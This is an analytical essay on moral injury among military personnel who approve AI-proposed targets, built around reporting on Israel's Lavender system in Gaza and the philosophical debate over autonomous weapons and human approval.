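# Moral Injury Among Personnel Who Approve Machine-Generated Targets

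## What approvers do and what moral injury means

Some armed forces now use software that proposes people or buildings to attack. A human must still approve each of these machine-generated targets before a strike. This approver may be an intelligence analyst who reviews the proposal or a commander who authorises the bombing. Moral injury is lasting psychological, social or spiritual harm that follows a breach of a person's deep moral beliefs or a betrayal by an authority the person trusted. Clinicians first applied the idea to combat veterans and later extended it to health workers, police and rescue crews. Whether it also applies to approvers is an open question and hard to study. No known study has measured moral injury in approvers as a group, and most of the relevant evidence comes from other occupations or from a small number of people who spoke anonymously.

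### The Lavender procedure

The case with the most public detail is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel. Nearly all of that detail comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war and worked first-hand with AI tools for choosing whom to kill, and all spoke anonymously. Lavender proposes people as targets, while a sister system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings.

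In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed a militant in his family home only if he was a senior commander. An officer first had to "incriminate" him, which meant cross-checking the evidence of his rank, finding out where he lived and confirming that he was at home. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen men. After 7 October the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home, but it had no ready list of the junior members because it had not routinely tracked them. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, had complained that humans were a "bottleneck" both in locating new targets and in approving them.

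Lavender is trained on data about known operatives of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza. It learns which features they share, searches for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. The commander's book lists features that could raise a rating in such a system, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing address often. One officer remarked that people in a war change phones all the time. A source who had worked with the data scientists said they also trained the software on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and that this made it more likely to pick out civilians.

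Somebody then has to decide how high a rating must be for a person to become a target. B., a senior officer, said the army lowered the threshold on days when targets ran short, and superiors shouted at his team for more. At its peak the list held 37,000 people. When the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, police officers and civil defence workers also appeared on the list.

According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender had correctly identified the person's tie to Hamas in 90% of cases. On that basis, the army let officers adopt the whole list without having to ask why the software had picked a man or look at the raw intelligence. Critics usually quote the other 10% as the error rate, but it comes from one sample at whatever threshold applied at the time, and the threshold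 kept changing. A lower threshold lets in people who resemble known militants less closely, so it should produce a larger share of mistakes. The rate also depends on how loosely the checkers understood "tie to Hamas".

Human review came next, and B. said it took about 20 seconds for junior targets. He checked that the target was a man, which he could do by listening to a voice. The reasoning was that the armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Officers made fuller checks at first but dropped them once the software seemed to get most cases right. B. did dozens of these reviews a day and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The voice check could not catch an error he called common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or an unconnected man.

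At that pace, thirty reviews take ten minutes. If the 10% figure held, about three of those thirty men did not belong to Hamas's military wing. The officer knew the error rate but could not tell which men had been misidentified.

After a man passed the review, officers entered his name into tracking programs. One of these, called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when he came home to his family, and a targeting officer then marked the house. One source recalled adding some 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The last step was to estimate how many civilians would die with the target. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. remembered the limit as 15, then five, then higher again. The army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander.

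In its explanation of these tools, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says that an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing legal, humanitarian and operational considerations. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) also places the final decision with the commander. According to the officers, however, standing rules had already settled much of that judgement. These rules included the blanket adoption of the list and a limit on civilian deaths that A., an officer in a targeting room, said he could reach without special permission. Another source said he had personally authorised the bombing of "hundreds" of homes. "Approver" therefore covers people at several points in the chain who know different things. One has heard a voice, another has seen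 an estimate of how many people are in a house, and a third has authorised the strike.

### The military's reply

The IDF rejects most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for every strike. The IDF repeats these points in its explanation, last updated in October 2026, and adds that the intelligence officers who identify targets do not decide to strike them.

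These two accounts may be closer than they sound. Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, observes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second review. The war crimes researcher suggests that the army correctly describes what the tools are for and how targeting is supposed to run, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks. Public statements by the Israeli military give some support to the claim of haste. They report 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott roughly estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. That rate is weaker evidence for the Lavender story than it seems, because those hours fall well before the date the officers gave for the blanket adoption of the list, and Elliott grants that the army had probably validated some of the targets earlier. A former military lawyer who replied beneath the article objected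 that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that unnamed sources call for extreme caution.

The sources disagree even on dates, and their accounts cannot all be right. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, before the army stopped it, mainly to save munitions. Others said permission to adopt the list came about two weeks in, and one said everyone Lavender had marked was added to the tracking programs only some weeks later. Andersin concedes that the reports are difficult to verify, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also concedes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this concerns the quality of the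 proposals more than the conduct of the people who approved them.

The argument resumed in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered a documentary whose title is the army's acronym for collateral damage. The two directors explain in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers who had worked behind screens. According to i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026), a military official answered that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had all served in the first, with no access to the later ones. This is hard to reconcile with the account of an officer in the film who describes giving clearance to bomb homes in which he had been listening to families. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* raises a better objection. It notes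 that even B., the man with the 20-second check, said that permission to bomb remained subject to an examination of collateral damage, so he was never the only safeguard. But that examination may have been a weak safeguard, since B. also said that in the first week "we attacked almost without considering collateral damage".

Both sides agree that a human had to give approval. They disagree about whether that approval was a real check or only a nominal one, which procedure requires but which the person gives with too little time, information or freedom to refuse a bad strike. In the opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that once approvals take seconds, a human signature reveals very little about who is dying or why. Even if that is true, a particular person still gave the approval.

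### What moral injury is

The American psychiatrist Jonathan Shay brought the term "moral injury" into psychiatry through his work with veterans of the Vietnam War. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* (Acampora, Munch-Jurisic and colleagues, 2026) describes how he compared his patients to Achilles in the *Iliad*, whose commander Agamemnon betrays him. Shay used the Greek word *themis*, roughly "what's right", for the moral order that an army's members share and rely on. On his account, moral injury happens when someone in legitimate authority violates that order, for instance by making capricious decisions or exposing soldiers to needless risk. The violation wrongs the soldiers and breaks their trust.

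In 2009, Brett Litz and colleagues broadened the concept to include wrongs that a person commits, fails to prevent, witnesses or learns about, provided these go against deeply held moral beliefs and expectations. They also shifted the emphasis from what had gone wrong between a soldier and those in command, which was Shay's focus, to a person's inability to reconcile an event with what they believe. Their paper is by far the most cited in the field, with close to 4,000 citations by Acampora and colleagues' count, and most later questionnaires and treatments build on it.

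An approver could fall under either version. Suppose an officer's superiors assured him that the list was sound and then shouted for more names. If he later decides that they misled him, he has a grievance of Shay's kind, even if he thinks he did nothing wrong. The 2009 version covers an officer who approved the wrong man as a target or who let the fuller checks lapse without protest. It also covers learning about a wrong, which matters here because officers said that the target sometimes turned out not to have been in the house when the bomb fell.

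Acampora and colleagues, writing as philosophers, think the inward turn was a mistake. They offer no finished replacement, but they want researchers to treat moral injury as a disruption of relationships, partly because the leading treatments already work on relationships. If moral injury requires a breached belief, an approver who sincerely thinks the strikes were right cannot be morally injured by his own part in them, even if he approved many strikes on the wrong people. If it is a rupture with other people, his convictions protect him less, because his family or old unit may cut him off.

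On either view, the legality of a strike does little to settle whether approving it causes moral injury. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* (Griffin, Warner and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can act within their rules of engagement and still see what they did as a violation of their own beliefs. An approver could follow the IDF's procedure exactly and still suffer moral injury.

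Clinicians most often associate moral injury with guilt, the painful sense of having done wrong, and shame, the painful sense of being a bad person. The two often occur together, but an officer can feel guilty about approving a strike on one house in Gaza and otherwise think well of himself. Other symptoms include withdrawal from friends and family and a loss of meaning in life or work.

### Events, injuries and how to count them

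People use "moral injury" loosely for both a cause and its effect, and the 2009 wording encourages this because committing, failing to prevent, witnessing and learning about an act are all events. Researchers therefore speak of a potentially morally injurious event, meaning one of a kind that can cause moral injury, whether or not it does so in a given person. Taking 20 seconds to approve a man who may be a civilian as a target looks like such an event, but the officer who did it is not necessarily injured. Griffin and colleagues note that most people who go through such an event develop no clinically significant problem, and that milder, shorter-lived moral distress can be useful when it pushes someone to make amends or speak up.

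Older questionnaires such as the Moral Injury Events Scale, which many studies have used, record how far respondents report having been exposed to morally injurious events. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the events did lasting harm. The newer Moral Injury and Distress Scale measures exposure and harm separately. Respondents first report whether they did, failed to do or witnessed something that troubled them, and describe it in their own words. They then rate 18 possible reactions over the past month, such as feeling guilty or avoiding support because others would not understand, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). A total of 27 or more out of 72 indicates probable moral injury and a need for proper evaluation.

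Griffin and colleagues gave this scale to American combat veterans, health workers and first responders, and analysed the 645 whose descriptions showed a potentially morally injurious event. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers, and found that 74.7% had minimal symptoms, 20.2% moderate and 5.1% severe. The boundary between moderate and severe is uncertain because the severe group has only 33 people and one of the standard tests did not favour three groups over two. The broad result, that exposure is common but severe injury is not, agrees with a nationally representative study they cite, in which 5.9% of US combat veterans screened positive.

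The 5% figure should not be applied to approvers. The survey counted people as combat veterans only if they had deployed to a combat zone, so an officer who cleared strikes from an office in his own country might well have been screened out. The scale also relies on respondents to recognise and report their own wrongs, and Griffin and colleagues had to set aside 279 answers that were too vague or did not describe a relevant event. Litz, whose 2009 paper did much to define the field, has worried that the field's scales may be unreliable for much the same reason, because they depend on the patient's own judgement of the event and its consequences. An approver who never learned whom a strike killed would have little to report.

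People most often confuse moral injury with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). PTSD is a formal diagnosis, and the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Exposure through images on a screen counts only if it is work-related. Typical symptoms are intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and a constant state of alarm. Moral injury requires a breach of conscience or trust, but the person need not have been in danger. An analyst who only ever heard a man's voice might have trouble meeting the exposure requirement for PTSD but could still be convinced of having helped to kill an innocent family.

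Moral injury and PTSD overlap heavily. The DSM-5 counts persistent guilt and shame among the possible symptoms of PTSD, and of the 33 people with severe moral injury in the American survey, only three (9.1%) scored within normal limits for both post-traumatic stress and depression. Those three are weak evidence that moral injury can occur alone. A study of approvers that reports only PTSD rates can therefore miss some people whose trouble is mainly moral and count others as having PTSD.

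Moral injury is not a separate diagnosis. The DSM now acknowledges that moral and spiritual problems play a part in mental health, which Acampora and colleagues regard as an initial framework for identifying moral injury in the clinic. An army that counts its psychiatric casualties by diagnosis could therefore have many morally injured approvers without recording moral injury in its statistics.

Evidence on whether approvers suffer moral injury, and on what distinguishes those who do, has to come from their own testimony and, less directly, from drone crews and other people whose work plays some part in killing. One officer may be troubled for years by men he had no means of telling apart, while another approves the same names and never thinks of them again. Neither their feelings of guilt nor a moral injury score above or below 27 can show whether either officer is to blame.

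## The view that machines lift the burden of killing

The argument over whether machines would make killing easier on the people who do it began well before Lavender became public. Most of it concerned autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them. Supporters and critics of these weapons often both predict that soldiers who hand decisions to a machine will feel less guilt. Supporters welcome this, while critics think the missing guilt is itself a kind of damage. Both sides rely more on philosophy and history than on studies of soldiers, and few of them began by considering officers who approve targets proposed by software.

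### Less guilt as a benefit

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's guidelines for autonomous weapons, wrote in *Army of None* (2018) that if such weapons "bore the burden of killing, fewer soldiers would presumably suffer from moral injury" (quoted in Alexander, *Conscientious Centaurs*, 2025). He added that this would be better from a purely utilitarian standpoint, which looks only at the total amount of suffering. However, he did not endorse the weapons. He wrote that someone should bear the moral burden of war, and asked what sort of people we would be if we handed it to machines.

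In a 2018 Carnegie Council talk on his book *Army of None*, Scharre gave an example of what a machine might miss. In Afghanistan, a girl of five or six walked around his sniper team's position with some goats, reporting on it by radio, and Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. The laws of war set no minimum age for a combatant, so in Scharre's view the team could lawfully have shot her. When the men later discussed what to do in a similar situation, nobody suggested shooting the child. Scharre said a machine programmed to follow the law would have killed her.

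Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar (2022), in *A Taste of Armageddon*, develop the idea that Scharre mentions only briefly. Drawing on virtue ethics, which centres on character, they treat moral injury as a deterioration of character that a just society has a duty to prevent. If machines can prevent it, that is a moral reason to use them, apart from any military advantage. Alexander reads them as saying that replacing soldiers with machines is ethically imperative, but their summary is more guarded. They weigh moral injury against moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice, and find "problematic trade-offs" for military virtue. For example, soldiers who never have to decide whether to kill might avoid moral injury but lose their moral judgement.

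The philosopher Erich Riesen gives a fuller argument in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a summary of his journal paper on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. Bradley Strawser had defended drones on the principle that an army fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to a risk of death it could avoid without becoming less effective. Riesen extends this principle to psychological risk and to moral risk, the risk of becoming culpable, which he thinks is bad for the culpable person. So he argues that if an autonomous weapon obeyed the laws of war as reliably as the average system with a human in control, an army would have a strong reason to use it even if it were no better at sparing civilians. In his view, advocates of a ban must offer stronger reasons against such weapons, and he leaves the final verdict open.

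In Riesen's account, the blame for a wrongful killing moves from young soldiers to commanders, manufacturers, governments and the international bodies that decide how much error to tolerate, and he hopes the guilt will move with it. He also thinks guilt does less harm when more people share it. He compares two ways the United States could decide on a drone strike against a house that holds three important terrorists and three civilians. In one, a single commander decides. In the other, a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders takes a secret vote. If both would wrongly order the strike, Riesen prefers the panel because each member would be less culpable.

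Riesen argues that sharing culpability among several people makes it less bad, even if the total amount stays the same. He compares it to pain, since it is worse for one person to suffer 100 units than for 100 people to suffer one unit each. He thinks the badness of a person's culpability grows more than proportionally with its amount. If it grew with the square, for instance, the badness would be 121 for a commander with 11 units, but would total 11 for eleven panellists with one unit each.

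This arithmetic depends on culpability being divided among the people who vote for a strike, which Riesen assumes more than he argues for. If each person who votes for a wrongful strike is as culpable as the lone commander would have been, then a bare majority of six makes the total culpability six times greater. The psychological half of his case is also uncertain. In reply to a reader, he called it a "hunch" that sharing responsibility protects people from PTSD, and said the question was empirical. Another reader asked about whoever "presses the button", and pointed out that some people who worked on the atomic bomb later felt guilty. Riesen answered that the risk should fall as people get further from the killing, but acknowledged in the same reply that drone pilots can develop PTSD as often as troops on the ground.

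MacIntosh (2015), in *PTSD Weaponized; a Theory of Moral Injury*, had already seen this problem with what he called "moral offloading". He noted that soldiers often feel guilty about killings that were justified or accidental, so an army can't protect them simply by making sure that its killings are just. It might do better to give the decision to a machine. But people still have to program the machine and order it into battle, and MacIntosh thought they "may face a guilt of their own". He was particularly interested in commanders who are exhausted by making one hard moral decision after another, far from any danger. An approver is more like those commanders than like the soldier whom the machine relieves.

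### Less guilt as a harm

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote Cappuccio and colleagues as saying that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers moral injury even if the AI is too crude to solve complex ethical problems. They call such arguments compelling but superficial. Defenders of autonomous weapons often point out that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage and fear, which machines do not feel. Renic and Schwarz accept the point about rage, but reply that some of the worst killing in history was dispassionate. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by counting enemy dead, which rewarded troops for killing and encouraged them to treat almost anyone in local dress as a possible enemy. One US medic said the system had wrecked "our value system". Renic and Schwarz also discuss colonial wars and the Nazi camps, but deny that autonomous weapons are morally close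 to genocide.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Kelman described three processes that lead ordinary people to take part in sanctioned killing. Authorization means that a person leaves the moral question to someone in charge and acts without really making a decision. Routinization divides the killing into small tasks, so moral questions have fewer chances to come up and people concentrate on doing the job properly. Dehumanization strips the victims of their standing as people. Kelman thought it affected the perpetrator too, because a person who only obeys and repeats a routine stops acting on his own values.

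Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons intensify all three. The authority comes from the machine, which seems neutral and more intelligent than its operator, and people tend to trust automated recommendations too much, a habit called automation bias. The system also reduces the target to a pattern in data. An operator with seconds to act becomes an ".exe module", a piece of the program that runs when called. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) uses Kelman's terms in the same way to explain the danger of moral deskilling.

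Renic and Schwarz write more about lost agency than about guilt, but their argument implies that someone who never really decides, and who doesn't think of the target as a person, would feel little guilt. He would sleep well and would probably score near zero on a moral injury questionnaire. Supporters could point to him as a success, while Renic and Schwarz would see a man who had lost something. Counting symptoms cannot settle which of them is right. MacIntosh lists numbness and "moral callousing" among the forms that moral injury can take, so if he is right, a soldier who feels nothing may already be injured.

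*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on responsibility for civilian harm in teams of people and AI, places moral disengagement and moral injury at opposite ends of a scale. People who are morally disengaged feel too little responsibility for what they do, and people with moral injury feel too much. The ideal, moral engagement, lies between them. The scale is useful, but it defines moral injury as an exaggerated sense of responsibility. An approver who cleared the wrong man after a 20-second check and feels terrible about it may have judged his own part correctly. The paper also suggests using AI to limit how much disturbing material each operator sees, by length or severity, and to spread it across a team. Renic and Schwarz would presumably suspect that this makes the routine more comfortable.

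*Crimes of Dispassion* gives good historical evidence that people can kill in an orderly way and without much passion. Its evidence about what they feel afterwards is weaker, and two details in the article count against the prediction. It opens with Claude Eatherly, a US Air Force pilot who felt immense guilt over his fairly minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima and became a psychiatric patient. In a note on the American drone programme, Renic and Schwarz also concede that dehumanization worked mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts describe the strikes as intimate and psychologically hard on the crews.

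### Heller's reply

The fullest published exchange on these ideas is with Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law who argued in 2023 that autonomous weapons may one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, accused him of treating human beings as defective machines. They doubted that the technology would live up to its makers' claims, warned that it could "deaden our moral imagination", and objected that only a human being can grasp the moral meaning of killing.

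Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argued that critics of these weapons simply assume that wars fought by humans are more humane, which he called "anthropo-optimism". He wrote that soldiers are biased, tired and frightened, and that nobody has shown how to train these faults out of them. He could see no moral objection to using a machine that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do in a given kind of fighting, but he would join the campaign to ban such machines if they never reached that standard.

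Heller's argument is a good reply to the claim that colder killing means more wrongful killing, which Renic and Schwarz support mainly by historical analogy. It does not address their claim that such killing degrades the killer. Heller was answering their commentary on his own work, not *Crimes of Dispassion*, and he says almost nothing about what soldiers feel. Presumably he would think a soldier's moral condition matters little compared with a civilian's death. Riesen, oddly, is closer to Renic and Schwarz, since he too thinks that what killing does to the killer matters in its own right. He considers a soldier with nothing to feel guilty about better off, whereas they would want to know how the soldier came to feel no guilt.

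Alexander, a US Navy officer, thinks both sides wrongly assume that operators will feel little or no responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does, and he notes that research on the question is sparse. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with people who direct robot swarms, similarly questions the supposed duty to use remote and autonomous systems, because physical distance does not reliably create psychological distance.

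### When a human still has to say yes

Lavender and the Gospel are not autonomous weapons, as Schwarz herself says in an interview with *Tank* magazine. They propose targets, and people approve them. Arguments about weapons that act alone may therefore not apply to these systems, and one side's arguments apply better than the other's.

The supporters' argument is much weaker for people who approve machine-generated targets. Scharre's prediction was about a world in which machines bear the burden of killing, and an approver still bears some of it. Riesen compares autonomous weapons with systems that keep a human in the loop, and that human is the person he hopes to spare. He describes plenty of modern military technology as semi-autonomous, meaning that machines observe and act while a person decides whom to target. Lavender nearly reverses this, because the software proposes targets and people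 briefly check them and carry out the bombing. Riesen's argument also requires a system that obeys the laws of war as reliably as human-controlled ones do, and a 90% hit rate in a single sample is far from establishing that.

Riesen admits that spreading responsibility might be bad in the case of drones, because a pilot who feels less responsible might kill more people unjustly. He thinks autonomous weapons avoid this problem, since a machine behaves the same however responsible anyone feels. But the worry still applies to people who approve machine-generated targets, because they may check each name less carefully if they feel less responsible for it.

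The chain of approval in Gaza involved several people, like the panel that Riesen proposes to share the blame, but his panellists all hear the whole case before they vote. The Israeli approvers each saw a different fragment of the case and could assume that someone else had done the real checking. The sign-off also ties a particular junior officer to each death, which works against Riesen's hope that blame will move up the chain.

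The critics' argument carries over much better. Within weeks of the first reports about the Gospel, Renic and Schwarz applied their argument to it in *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023) and called the comfort people take in a human sign-off "misplaced". They pointed out that approvers are unlikely to know what data the system uses or how anyone measured its success rate, and that people under time pressure tend to prefer action to inaction. In their commentary on Heller they added an American example, Project Maven, where a person may have to authorise as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. B. said he spent less than half that time on a junior militant. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, similarly argues that some systems reduce the human to a "nominal input" and can erode judgement much as autonomous weapons do.

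Kelman's processes may describe the approver even better than the commander who launches an autonomous weapon, since the commander may decide once while the approver repeats the same small task all day. In Gaza, the blanket adoption of Lavender's list supplied the authorization, and the voice check was a routine small enough to keep approvers from thinking about the larger question. One officer said that the machine made killing easier. But B. later told a journalist that he had been little more than a stamp. A man who had really lost his judgement would hardly have noticed this, so the relief may last only as long as the routine does.

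Heller argues that how much to worry about approvers depends on how good the software is. He grants that Israel's reliance on Lavender and the Gospel is a significant cause for concern. Still, if such systems helped soldiers identify targets more accurately, he would say that they enable human choice more than they hamper it. Automation bias does harm only when the machine is wrong, and when it is right, the danger is that a person will overrule it for no good reason. Heller concludes that we want humans in the loop only when we cannot trust the machine.

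By that reasoning, approval is worth having only if the approver can catch the machine's mistakes, which takes time and information. Scharre's team had watched the girl walk around them with her goats, so they could see that she was a child. An officer with 20 seconds and a voice recording could not have protected an older boy carrying a militant's phone. An approver in name only adds very little protection for civilians, and he may still have to live with having approved the strike.

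Supporters of the machines also tend to compare single strikes, as Riesen does with his commander and his panel, but software also changes the number of strikes. Renic and Schwarz say that systems like the Gospel exist to expand the list of targets rather than refine it, and Lavender expanded it greatly. If an officer felt a tenth of the guilt over each name but approved fifty times as many, and guilt simply added up, he would end up with five times as much. MacIntosh thinks moral injury probably depends on the dose, although he offers no measurements. Repetition might instead make the officer numb.

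## The view that approving without real control still injures

Giving up most of the decision may make an approver feel more guilt afterwards, because he still puts his name to it. Both sides in the debate over autonomous weapons tend to assume the opposite, that a person who decides less will feel less guilt. In September 2026 Jesse Kirkpatrick, a research professor at George Mason University who studies military ethics and moral injury, said that moral injury could arise from "nominal responsibility without genuine control" (quoted in Campbell, 2026, *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield*). He was talking about AI-assisted decisions in general, and he cautioned that whether AI increases moral injury at all is still an open question.

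Approving targets without real control could cause moral injury in at least three ways. The lack of control could itself be harmful, the approver could come to feel that the machine's acts were his own, or he could conclude that his superiors had used him. These explanations make different predictions about who suffers and when, so evidence could in principle tell them apart.

### Responsibility without control

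A cook on an air base has no say in whom the aircraft bomb, so he can tell himself that the deaths are not his doing. An officer who approved a strike can't say this so easily, because he was formally the person who could have stopped it, and the 2009 definition of moral injury covers failing to prevent a wrong as well as committing one. If he had only 20 seconds and a voice recording to go on, he also can't point to a mistake and resolve to do better.

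The ethicist Jai Galliott made a related point several years earlier in *The soldier's tolerance for autonomous systems* (2018). In a passage that Alexander quotes, he suggests that a system may morally injure its operator if it limits his ability to oversee killing in keeping with his own values and those of his armed force. The harm comes from being unable to act on his conscience, so he need not believe that any particular strike was wrong. Galliott later co-wrote *A Taste of Armageddon*, which argues that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers moral injury. The two positions are compatible if these weapons spare the soldiers they replace completely but harm those who stay to supervise them, as approvers do.

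Armies can put operators in this position without intending to. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes how an organisation turns a requirement for human oversight into an on-screen prompt that the operator must confirm. The operator remains formally responsible but may lose any practical way to interrupt the process or interpret the situation differently.

The best experimental evidence on this question is against this view. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI had blocked none, two, four or five of them, depending on the group. In the last flight every action led to a crash,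 so everyone experienced a failure. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

People who had only one available action felt less morally responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. That group resembles approvers fairly closely, since each person faced a single proposal, a short time limit and a theoretical right to refuse. They rejected the proposed action in only 22 of about 700 decisions. If approvers react the same way, a nominal role should produce less guilt.

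This result may not carry over to people who approve strikes on family homes. Faas and colleagues recruited participants online and had them rate their responsibility minutes after a simulated parcel drone crashed, whereas moral injury is a lasting condition that may develop much later. The ratings also fell without disappearing. People with two available actions felt about as responsible as people with six, so a small amount of choice was enough to restore the feeling, even though it did not improve their decisions. An approver's sense of responsibility may therefore depend largely on whether he thinks he could have said no. He may feel like a rubber stamp while doing the work and decide only later, perhaps after hearing that a colleague refused, that he had a choice all along.

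The experiment also bears on Riesen's hope that guilt will shift to manufacturers and commanders. The participants with one action took less responsibility themselves, but they did not hold the AI's developer any more responsible than the other groups did. Faas and colleagues did not ask about the organisation that deployed the drone, which would be the closest equivalent to an army's commanders.

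If approving strikes without real control causes moral injury, then among officers who approved similar strikes, those with the least time, information and freedom to refuse should be the most affected. Officers who made fuller checks early in the war should be less troubled by those approvals than by the later, faster ones. Analysts who had just as little control but never had to sign should be less affected than those who signed. If the Faas result carries over to real strikes, the most hurried approvers should instead feel the least guilt.

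### Standards other than the rules of war

An approver with little control could still try to reassure himself that he followed the rules, but Christian Enemark, a scholar of international relations, explains why this might not work. Just war theory, the dominant way of judging violence in war, requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. Enemark argues in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* that someone who kills can pass this test and then judge the same act again by a personal standard of how a good person behaves. Assuring an approver that the civilian deaths were unintended or proportionate may therefore not address what troubles him.

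Enemark gives three reasons why drone crews in particular might judge themselves harshly. The first is that soldiers have traditionally earned permission to kill by risking their own lives, and without that risk killing can seem closer to slaughter. Some people in much more dangerous jobs have felt this too, including the former sniper Frank Percy Crozier, who wrote in 1937 of the "cool, calculated murder of defenceless men" and said that he had to give it up. The second reason is that drone operators who go home to their families each evening keep returning to a society where killing is forbidden, while soldiers abroad spend months among comrades who do the same work. The third is that operators may watch a man's ordinary life on camera for hours or days before the strike.

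An intelligence officer who approves strikes from a base in his own country, far from the men on his list, may face much the same risk and have much the same daily life at home as the operator Kirkpatrick describes, but that operator also watches his targets through a camera. Kirkpatrick speaks of a "paradox of distance" and imagines an operator who watches a man plant a bomb in the morning, buy milk in the afternoon and teach his children football in the evening before taking part in a strike on him. B. knew his junior targets as a name and a voice. The officer in the film *NAZA* who listened to families before he cleared their homes for bombing is much closer to Kirkpatrick's operator.

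Enemark cites a case that resembles Israeli officers' use of "Where's Daddy?" to catch men at home in Gaza. Brandon Bryant, who aimed missiles for American drones, recalled following five men who were carrying explosives through Afghanistan. The crew waited for the men to make camp and fall asleep, then killed them. Bryant later called his part in it "cowardly murder", although the men were plausible military targets.

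Enemark thinks that operators find it easier to justify strikes that protect friendly troops under fire. If this holds for approvers, a clean legal record should give them little protection from moral injury, and strikes on junior men at home should trouble them more than strikes on fighters in battle. Enemark aimed to highlight the risk, not measure it, and accepts that many people who kill are never morally injured, some because following the rules is enough justification for them and others because they stop seeing the target as a person.

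### Feeling the machine's acts as one's own

Alexander, a Navy chaplain and former Army infantry officer, thinks that operators will feel the weight of what a weapon does even when the weapon decides by itself. He draws on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who rejected the sharp division between people who act and tools that they merely use. Latour says that when a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, the chimp and the stick together reach the banana, as a "collective" that can do something neither could do alone.

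Alexander finds the same idea in the creed that US Marines learn about their rifles, which includes the line "We will become part of each other." A Marine who shoots somebody does not blame the rifle. One objection is that a Marine, unlike the operator of an autonomous weapon, chooses his target. Alexander replies that the Marine can't control the bullet after firing it, since the wind may shift or someone may step into its path, but this reply is weak because the Marine still chose whom to shoot at. His comparison with an infantry commander is better. The commander sends out Marines who make their own decisions, and he feels the burden if one of them commits a crime that he neither ordered nor could have stopped.

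He also uses research on how soldiers treat robots. Bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their machines, held something like funerals for them, and occasionally risked their own lives to protect them. But one study he quotes found that a robot can feel like part of oneself when one steers it directly, while people respond to an autonomous robot much as they respond to another person. If so, his argument faces a difficulty, because more autonomy should weaken the union that the rifle creed describes. The operator would feel like a commander, who can be ashamed of a subordinate but can also blame him. Lavender, which produces a list of names and ratings, gives approvers even less to bond with than a robot does.

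A deeper problem with Latour's collective is that it does not settle who carries the guilt. If the officer and the software kill together, the officer might feel that he did all of it, because only he has a conscience, which is Alexander's view. He might equally feel that he did only part of it. Participants in the drone experiment were closer to the second attitude, since those with a real choice spread responsibility between themselves, the AI and its developer. Faas and colleagues think these participants were treating the AI as a moral agent. Most philosophers would call that a mistake, but the belief could still lighten a person's guilt.

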